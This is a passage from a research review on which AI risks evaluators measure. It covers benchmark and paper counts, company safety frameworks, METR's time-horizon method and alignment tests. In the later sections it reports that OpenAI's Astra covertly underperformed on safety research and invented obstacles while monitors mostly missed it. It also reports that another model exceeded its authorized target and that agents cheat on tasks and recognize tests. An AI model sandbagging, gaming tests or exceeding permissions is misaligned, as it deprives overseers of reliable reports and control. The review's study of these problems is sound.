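This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Developers' reports were included because the developer had released a model, so they scored 0 on any subject they left out, while outside studies were included because a search had found an evaluation of one of the seven subjects. Suppose 3 out of 10 developers and 3 out of 10 outside groups publish a fully detailed evaluation of bias, which scores 3, and the rest publish nothing on bias. The developers would average 0.9, but the outside groups would average 3 because the search would not find the other seven groups.

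The scores also measure how detailed a report is, which may differ from how much testing the developer did or how good that testing was. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. They also excluded reports from METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study therefore provides no direct count for any of the three meanings of "long horizon".

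The study by Reuel and colleagues is more useful for explaining why developers neglect a subject, because they also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said developers often run evaluations only if they support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or are required by regulation. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the most consistently reported subject. One interviewee said people know better how to measure it, and called the other subjects "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Others said companies worry about their reputations.

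Several developers used to report environmental costs in detail, so they could evidently measure them, but reporting later fell sharply. One interviewee explained that "the environment has become a touchy subject". Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators, and Reuel and colleagues say this subject lacks reliable methods. They conclude that some gaps come from difficulty and others from a decision to give the subject low priority.

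Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to rate how well 13 organizations share information about the effects of their models. The public now has more data than ever on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are, or how AI has affected society more broadly. Companies put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns.

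These ratings are judgments on a rough scale from "limited" to "significant". Partnership on AI rates the sharing of usage data outside the leading organizations as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Like Reuel and colleagues, Partnership on AI measures what companies disclose, so a company that studied dependence among its users and kept the results private would look the same as one that never studied it.

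### Distance in time or diffuse harm

The table arranges the results by the three meanings of "long horizon".

| Study | Long tasks | Delayed effects | Future-system risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: 210 benchmarks | 68% use a single exchange | No separate count | No separate count; 2 look for unforeseen behavior |
| Prandi and colleagues: 194,955 questions | 851 short questions on planning | No category for them | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |
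| Chalkidis and Søgaard: about 18,000 papers from 2025 | No count | 10 papers on cognition and mental health | No count |
| Strauss and colleagues: 1,178 safety papers | Little company research on the safety of agents | None on addiction or relationships with chatbots | More company work on alignment, for present and future systems |
| Reuel and colleagues: 186 release reports, 248 later sources | No count | Effects on people and society left out | No count |
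| Li and colleagues: 40 agent benchmarks | Mostly constrained test environments | Outside the study's focus on agents' actions | One of ten risk categories; fewer tests of agents' own goals than of outside threats |
| Partnership on AI: 13 organizations | No rating | More data on use, little on harm | No rating |

No study covers all three meanings of "long-term" well. The evidence of neglect is most consistent for delayed effects, because both counts of papers found almost nothing on addiction. The evidence on long tasks is thin, because these studies excluded or barely covered tests such as METR's, which measure what agents can do on long tasks but don't score their safety. The results on risks from future systems are mixed.

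The testing of sabotage and dangerous capabilities shows that a distant risk can attract a lot of effort, while recent company reports contain little about harms that already occur, such as data centers' energy use and people's exposure to disturbing content when they moderate it. This suggests that evaluators don't simply neglect distant risks. Strauss and colleagues go further, arguing that commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk have led company researchers to favor speculative future dangers over the problems of products in use. Their alignment category is too broad to prove this.

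Whether a harm is diffuse seems to matter more than when it occurs. A diffuse harm is spread over many people or mixed with many other causes. A cyberattack usually has a victim and a date, and so would the most dramatic form of an AI system's escape from control. Lost skills and emotional dependence usually have no clear starting point, and their causes are hard to separate from the rest of a person's life.

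Bias is an exception. It can do small amounts of harm in millions of decisions, yet BBQ alone contains 58,492 questions about it. BBQ describes an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype, so a single answer can provide evidence of bias. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a user will be lonelier next year. This suggests that testers readily test for diffuse harms if they can find signs of them in the model's output.

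Yu and colleagues built a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, partly in conversations with several turns. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases. But Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was 14 times as high, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is a better guide to risk than the failure rate alone, and it required no long study. It is still an estimate of exposure to poor responses, and Yu and colleagues say it does not measure how many teenagers come to harm.

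Measurability is not the whole explanation either. Good tests for bias exist, but Reuel and colleagues found that developers now report less about it, and one interviewee said that the political climate had led the company to "downplay" it. Addiction is difficult to measure, but a company that profits from frequent use also has a reason not to look for it, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Separating them would require a harm that is easy to measure but bad for business, or one that is hard to measure but harmless to the company's reputation. Environmental impact is closest to the first kind, and companies report less about it than they used to.

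### Which counts show change over time

Prandi and colleagues provide data from only one point in time, and the main results of Yu and colleagues describe their whole sample at once, so neither set of results can show change over time. The other studies contain some information about change.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that safety papers at the conferences grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, or from 9% to 12% of all papers. Company documents covered cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction more in the last two years. Strauss and colleagues found that work on alignment and testing at companies grew rapidly, while work on bias declined. Li and colleagues found only two agent safety benchmarks from 2023, and the number grew fastest in 2025. At least some of the new effort has therefore gone to systems that act over several steps, which are harder to test than chatbots.

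Reuel and colleagues provide the longest series, with average scores for each quarter. Weighted by the number of models, the average score for environmental costs fell from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The score for bias fell from 0.9 to 0.6, and the score for sensitive content from 1.1 to 0.8. New developers that never reported much could explain part of the decline, but some individual developers also reported less over time. Meta reported its bias evaluations well for its early Llama models but only mentioned them vaguely for its most recent release. The decline may not have continued, since the score for bias rose to 1.1 in the last quarter covered, but that quarter included only 11 models.

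This pattern looks more like a change in what companies want to disclose than a drift toward what is easy to measure. Reporting on sensitive content, which interviewees considered relatively easy, did hold up best. But reporting on environmental costs fell the most, even though developers had already shown that they could do it.

### What counts miss

A count gives every item the same weight. Suppose a lab spends $1,000 on each of 50 small, quick benchmarks and $1 million on one slow study of its users. The benchmarks would make up 98% of the lab's evaluations but only about 5% of its spending. A count can also mislead in the other direction, if a lab publishes several cheap surveys about wellbeing but spends most of its budget on hacking tests. These studies do not record the money or staff time behind each test, so they cannot show how evaluators divide those resources.

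Items also differ in quality and in the seriousness of what they test. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. In the other 174 benchmarks, a mildly offensive reply and a dangerous one may count equally as failures.

Even a perfect count would need a standard for comparison, and it isn't obvious what that standard should be. Yu and colleagues cite data from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations, in which sexual content was roughly 120 times as common as self-harm. A benchmark that matched real use would have the same ratio of questions, but one that gave more weight to severity might have more questions about self-harm.

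Much testing never reaches a public benchmark or paper. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, and found 519 evaluations, 68% of which developers had carried out internally. The real number of evaluations is probably much higher, because this count includes only those that developers chose to cite.

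Developers may also be publishing less of their research. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite reporting that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If so, the count of papers could fall because of secrecy, without any drop in research.

Companies have good reasons to keep some dangerous-capability tests secret, since the details could help an attacker, so public counts probably understate the attention to hacking and weapons. Companies also hold the conversation records most useful for studying dependence and have little reason to publish a bad result, so the counts may understate work on dependence too. Outsiders cannot tell which is understated more without access to the unpublished tests.

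## What safety policies, governments and funders ask evaluators to test

Outsiders cannot count the tests that developers keep private, but the rules on what a developer's staff should test for are often public. Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy listing the catastrophic risks the company will look for in new models and the steps it will take if it finds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have also been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. One company's choice of risks can therefore affect what governments later require of its competitors.

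*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine covered two to four kinds of risk, usually a combination of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Most gave no reason for omitting others. No company committed to open-ended testing that might reveal kinds of risk missing from its list, and only Meta and Cohere described even a moderately structured way to find such risks after release. The comparison covers only written promises, so a company may test for more than its framework mentions.

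Cohere was unusually open about why it left autonomy, self-replication, and radiological and nuclear weapons off its list of risks. It considered studies of these risks "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is evidence that weak methods can keep a risk off a company's list, and it is more direct than any count of benchmarks. Cohere's decision may still have been right, since a company may learn little from a bad test.

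### OpenAI's conditions for a required test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes measurability an explicit condition. OpenAI "tracks" a risk, meaning that it tests every major new model for it, only if the risk meets all of these criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify how advanced AI would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable.** Testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm.
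- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It lists five other subjects as "research categories" and promises to develop better tests for them. These are sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

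OpenAI had previously tracked autonomy, self-replication and self-improvement together. The 2025 revision kept self-improvement as a tracked risk and moved the other two to a research category, because OpenAI thought it did not understand well enough how they would lead to severe harm. Some subjects are in a research category partly because they are hard to measure well, but others are there because they could weaken safeguards without directly causing harm.

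A company can require tests for a risk from future systems if it can define a threshold, as OpenAI has done for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower threshold if it helps as much as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher threshold requires AI to outperform human research scientists, or AI progress to be five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

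Delayed effects are more likely to fail the last criterion. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and each loses $20 of income a year because they stop practicing a skill. The total loss is $10 billion a year and adds up to $200 billion after 20 years, which is severe by OpenAI's definition. But people wouldn't feel the loss immediately, and they could remedy it by practicing again.

A good argument for this criterion is that a test before release is most valuable when nobody can undo the harm afterwards, whereas a developer can watch for slow harms and correct them. But somebody has to watch for them, and the counts of papers include hardly any work on addiction or lost skills.

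The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked until then. OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges require society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not specify which criteria. Measurability was probably not the main reason, since OpenAI had already been assessing models for persuasion. The argument that society must help solve the problem is weak, because legislators would need to know how persuasive models are before they could choose a remedy. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to self-replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

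Even for tracked risks, OpenAI starts with quick tests because, it says, it now releases models more often and needs evaluations that can keep up. Every covered model goes through automated tests that score proxies for a dangerous capability. An internal advisory group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by experts, or stop there if the scores are low. If the quick tests miss a capability, the group may never ask for the slower study that might have found it.

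### What a place on the list is worth

Evidence about a tracked category can affect how a company trains and monitors its models, as OpenAI's Astra model shows. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the framework's highest threshold for hacking, called Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to this evidence and to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

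On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. The hacking evidence was one of two reasons for the slowdown, so it is unclear how much of the response the test alone would have caused. Still, the framework gave staff a threshold and a required response. It has no threshold for persuasion or emotional dependence, so it would not require a response to even an alarming result on either.

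### What the law added

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to assess the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to look for other risks on a similar scale. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

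OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both sets of rules, restores manipulation to the list of risks a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion, but sets no threshold for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, because they depend on what many accounts do together. The Code therefore expanded the list of risks without creating a test comparable to those for hacking.

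Loss of control has three risk levels, which depend partly on how long a model can work alone and how well it can evade monitoring. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement.

The table compares OpenAI's two policies with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Risk | OpenAI's voluntary policy | OpenAI's policy for the EU and California | Google DeepMind |
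|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Required tests | Three defined levels | Defined capability level |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Required tests | Three defined levels | Defined capability level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Required tests | Defined levels, under loss of control | Defined capability levels |
| Deception and evading oversight | Research | Exploratory levels | A level for stealth and awareness of its situation |
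| Manipulation | Left out | Mainly monitoring after release | Exploratory capability level |
| Emotional dependence and lost skills | No category | No category | No category |

A risk can enter a safety framework before its tests are mature, as manipulation did at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) added the category in September 2025, and Google DeepMind (2026) still called its threshold exploratory in March 2026, while describing a way to test for the risk. In this test, researchers measure people's attitudes and randomly assign them to use no AI, an AI system explicitly instructed to steer them, or one without such instructions. They then measure attitudes again and observe what people do. This measures people directly, but only around the time of one experiment.

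The legal definition of a catastrophe also discourages testing for slow harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm follows California's law in its only numerical thresholds, which are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". The $10 billion annual loss in the earlier example is ten times the financial threshold, but no single incident causes it. OpenAI's definition is broader than these thresholds, so it could include such a harm, but the thresholds give staff no reason to look for one.

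Enforcement may make companies cautious about expanding their lists. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company can easily show that it ran a hacking test before release, but if it promised to detect growing dependence among its users, a court could later decide that it had failed. This gives companies a reason to promise what they can verify, although the frameworks had similar gaps before the law existed.

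Anthropic has moved away from the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Its current version, in force since July 2026, relies on regular risk reports with outside review. In the first of these reports, Anthropic says it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Reports can include uncertain evidence that can't be judged against a pass mark, which may help with risks from future systems, but the format doesn't help with harms outside the few risks Anthropic has selected.

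### Who pays for the tests

The frameworks list tests but not the money or staff behind them. Companies' own budgets probably matter most, since developers themselves run most of the evaluations they cite. Even basic facts about staffing can be disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July. OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

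Outside funders may have different priorities. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht writes that businesses will pay for "assurance", meaning tests of a narrow set of capabilities and risks that affect their products. He adds that donors concerned about AI safety have let evaluators look further ahead than this market would. If so, donors have partly offset a commercial preference for quick and useful tests, mainly in favor of testing for risks from future systems. Leicht gives no amounts, so his essay does not show how large this effect is.

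Sorting grants by topic would be a poor way to measure support for research on delayed effects. Anthropic's $5 million wellbeing program, for example, would count in full, but it advises applicants on scoring a chatbot's replies and might not fund any studies that follow users over time. Topic also doesn't show how much funding goes to testing long tasks, since a grant for "agent safety" could pay for tests that last two minutes or two days.

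Leicht also warns that evaluators' funding makes them politically vulnerable. Many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that want governments to require more evaluations, which looks like a conflict of interest even if both are sincere. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have since attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long supported work on catastrophic AI risk.

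Leicht suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses, while governments and independent groups decide which tests to order. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but it could worsen the bias toward what is easy to measure. Leicht says the market pays for narrow assurance, so slow studies would depend on whether governments and independent groups were willing to buy them.

### Why dramatic results get attention

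When OpenAI's o1 model was new, Leicht argued that the public and developers both reward dramatic findings about capability. Journalists and social media users respond to frightening new abilities. Developers can benefit because a result suggesting that a model can scheme or hack also suggests that it is powerful. Developers can encourage such work through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature at release. Leicht thinks this may displace research on models' tendencies and on specific ways harm could happen.

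Results about tendencies are harder to communicate. A headline that a model sabotages its work in 1% of tests attracts almost as much attention as one that says 50%. Over a million tasks, however, those rates would mean 10,000 and 500,000 cases of sabotage. A tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs 1% of the time, but about 9,500 to estimate its rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If most of the attention comes from the first case, the tester gains little from the other 9,200 runs.

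People also interpret the same result differently. If a model schemes after a tester gives it a strong reason to, people who already worried about scheming see a dangerous ability, while skeptics see a model doing what the test encouraged. Leicht therefore recommends more evidence on what models do without such encouragement and on how much their help would increase harm in practice, though both kinds of evidence are harder to produce than a demonstration.

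The argument is plausible, but the essay doesn't count how many evaluations are dramatic and how many are not, and later events only partly fit the argument. The Astra result delayed OpenAI's research at what the company called great cost, so a frightening finding is not always good publicity. Developers also publicize findings about tendencies. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models.

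Leicht also worried that people would get used to companies releasing models despite alarming results. At the time, no government required a model to achieve particular results before release. The EU now requires evaluations, but companies still set many of the thresholds.

A preference for drama can favor different tests than measurability bias does. A benchmark for hate speech is easy to score but rarely makes news. A demonstration that a model will deceive its developers can take months of work and receive worldwide attention. A preference for drama could therefore counteract measurability bias by drawing effort toward risks from future systems. Neither helps studies of emotional dependence much, because they are slow and usually find a small average effect instead of a striking example.

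### Present harms and catastrophic ones

Some critics say evaluators focus on catastrophic scenarios and neglect harms that AI already causes, while others say evaluators neglect catastrophic harms because present ones are easier to score.

Critics who say evaluations neglect present harms can cite the frameworks as evidence. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage excludes most discrimination and most harm to individual users, and Anthropic chose its few risks because they are catastrophic. Strauss and colleagues' claim about an "ideology" of existential risk is a version of this criticism. OpenAI replies that other parts of its safety work cover less severe harms, and that the high threshold ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is a fair answer if the other work has enough money and authority, but developers'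 public reporting on bias has declined, which is some reason to doubt that it does.

The claim that catastrophic risks receive too little attention relies mainly on public benchmarks, such as the six in which Prandi and colleagues found no questions about evading oversight. Safety frameworks partly support it, since OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category and Cohere left autonomy out. But the same frameworks require tests for hacking and biological weapons, so the claim does not hold for catastrophic risks in general.

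Sorting risks only into present and catastrophic ones hides this difference. The table also sorts them by how easily testers can score them.

| | Easier to score | Harder to score |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic** | Hacking, biological weapons: required tests in most frameworks | Evading oversight, self-replication: often research or exploratory levels |
| **Less severe or more diffuse** | Bias, hate speech: many public benchmarks, but little place in frameworks | Emotional dependence, lost skills: few papers and no category in the frameworks above |

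Within each row, the risks that are easier to score have more tests or firmer requirements. Measurability bias would produce this pattern, and it explains the record better than a simple preference for present or catastrophic harms. Other explanations are possible. Hacking is also the catastrophic risk closest to happening, as Astra's result suggests, and companies have commercial reasons not to promise tests for dependence.

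The record also doesn't show that either kind of work took resources from the other. A university researcher who builds a bias benchmark and a company team that tests for biological weapons usually draw on different budgets. One is more likely to displace the other inside a single company, or inside a regulator that has time to enforce only a few requirements.

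## Long tasks, and how far short tests predict later behavior

In its best-known measurement, the nonprofit METR rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It added longer tasks twice in 2026 as agents improved. Each extension was difficult because METR needs to know how long every task takes a person. This work is evidence that evaluators don't simply neglect whatever is slow to test.

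### How METR calculates a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. **METR times people.** It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. If nobody has completed it, a researcher estimates the time.
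2. **METR runs the agent.** The agent tries each task about six times, and software scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Staff then review suspicious successes, since agents sometimes cheat.
3. **METR fits a curve.** The curve gives the chance p that the agent completes a task that takes a person t hours:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p equals 1/2 when t equals h. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives closely similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

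The table shows two agents that both have a time horizon of four hours but differ in slope.

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate if β = 1 | Success rate if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which would be one hour for the first agent and two hours for the second.

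Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, but readers often misread them. As METR (2026) explains, a four-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for four hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every four-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

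The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder than one that takes two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

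### Why METR ran short of long tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, already described the new suite as nearly saturated. The best agents could do so many of the hardest tasks that METR had trouble finding where they start to fail.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. When the estimate was 14.5 hours, METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to eight or 20 hours.

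Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few of these tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks rely more often on researchers' estimates. METR's analysis suggests that correcting for this noise might cut the best agents' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

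In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by The Decoder, gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long, and METR warns on its page that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The rate of progress is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis under different assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed.

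### What longer tasks would cost

Adding harder tasks would solve the statistical problem. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At that rate, ten new tasks at each of 40, 80 and 160 hours, with two successful attempts at each task, would cost $280,000. That is expensive for one measurement, but only about a twentieth of the budget of Anthropic's grant program on wellbeing.

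Wages are therefore probably not the main obstacle. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs. METR would also have to pay those who failed, without getting a usable result. A 160-hour task takes one person four weeks of full-time work, and models improve quickly in the meantime. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its estimated horizon.

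METR says testing the agents also takes at least one to two weeks per model, because software breaks and people have to check for cheating. It has not measured every notable model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published time horizon.

Very long tasks are also harder to score. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier work, so software can check the results. A month-long project usually involves other people and changing goals. Lee points out that even afterwards, colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well.

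METR's latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

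METR kept pursuing longer tasks after they became expensive, and later began to include work that software cannot score, so it did not simply neglect what was hard to measure. But ease of measurement did affect which long tasks came first. For more than a year, METR's time horizon measure covered mostly software work with checkable answers, and METR says agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole.

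The horizon may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam used horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not ones METR measured, so part of the gap could come from the extrapolation.

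### What a long test adds to short ones

Because long tests are expensive, a tester might prefer to run short ones and use the results to calculate how an agent would do on a long task. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check whether this works. The tester divides the long task into stages, measures how often the agent passes each stage from a clean starting point, and multiplies the rates to predict how often it would pass the whole task. The tester then runs the whole task and compares the actual pass rate with the prediction.

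If an agent passes each stage of a ten-stage project 95% of the time, the stages are independent, and it can't recover from a failure, it would complete the project about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An agent that looks almost flawless in short tests would then fail about four long projects in ten, even if the length made no single stage harder.

Peng and colleagues measure the gap between prediction and result with the horizon residual, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted success rate to the observed rate.

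| Projects the agent completes | Horizon residual | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | The short tests predicted the result well |
| 30% | 0.69 | The agent did half as well as predicted, so something made the full project harder |
| 75% | −0.23 | The agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it corrected its own mistakes |

A residual of 0.69 could arise because the agent lost track of the goal or because its earlier changes damaged the code. To find the cause, a tester would have to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's record of earlier steps between stages.

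Testers also need many long runs. Under Peng and colleagues' approximate formula, a residual of 0.69, which corresponds to a halved success rate, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 1.02 with 100 attempts at each stage and 100 full projects. With only 20 full projects, the interval would extend almost to zero, and the tester could barely distinguish a halved success rate from bad luck. Peng and colleagues warn that the formula probably understates the uncertainty, because attempts at the same task are not fully independent.

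Their paper contains no experiments, but it collects evidence that long runs reveal something new. The ChainSWE benchmark arranges 304 software bugs in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each fix started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These are success rates for individual bugs, so the difference cannot come from small risks of failure compounding over a chain. In the benchmark's basic setup, nearly half of the failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when they started from correct code.

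In SWE-Marathon, which sets agents very large software projects, none of the 71 runs in which the agent condensed its history partway through succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. This difference is hard to interpret, because condensing the history may have caused the failures, or it may have happened mostly in runs that were already going badly.

Peng and colleagues propose the full comparison, but none of the studies they reviewed carried it out. It is also practical mainly for software, because a tester can save a copy of the code and restore it before each stage. A tester can't restore a chatbot's user to the state they were in before the first conversation, so tests of delayed effects have no matched short stages whose results can be multiplied.

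### Do alignment tests predict behavior elsewhere?

Small risks also accumulate in tests of behavior. If an agent exceeds its instructions in one step out of 1,000, a single-step test will almost always find no violation, but the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent steps is 63%. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real work as in the test, and recent evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic gives reason to doubt that.

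OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model when releasing it. The company had tested whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and varied how it described them. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the tasks as research on AI capabilities, but about 10% when it presented them as safety research. Sol showed essentially no gap.

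Sol was therefore much worse than Astra at staying within its authorized target, but better at working equally hard on both kinds of research. The tests measure different behavior, so the results are consistent, but someone who had relied on the first test to judge whether Astra would help with safety research would have been wrong.

The underperformance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, but it was concerned that Astra did worse without saying so. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

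OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behavior, but once staff noticed it, the company could measure it with an ordinary comparison. Knowing what to look for was harder than scoring the behavior, and a longer version of the earlier test might not have helped.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, show that the way a developer improves a test score affects how well the score predicts behavior outside the test. They trained older Claude models in several ways and checked whether improvements carried over to other situations. Training on cases like those in a test improved the model's score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. Someone who looked only at the test would have concluded that the model had become safer in general.

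Other kinds of training carried over much better. When Anthropic trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though it had played a different role in training. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. A short test can therefore be informative if the developer has not trained the model on similar cases, but an outside tester may need to know what was in the training data to check this.

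In its progress report, METR described models' ability to recognize tests as a serious obstacle to its plans for measuring how models tend to behave. It was considering methods for detecting when a model is thinking about being tested, as well as highly realistic simulations, though it was unsure whether these would be feasible. It also suggested that companies could track and investigate worrying behavior in real use. This would avoid the problem of artificial tests, but it would detect the behavior only after it had occurred.

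### Testing for risks from future systems

Predicting how a future model will behave is harder still. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that tests of current models cannot reliably forecast the abilities of later ones. Developers hope a model will show a weaker "precursor" ability before a dangerous one, giving them time to respond. This works only if such a precursor exists, testers can measure it, and it appears early enough.

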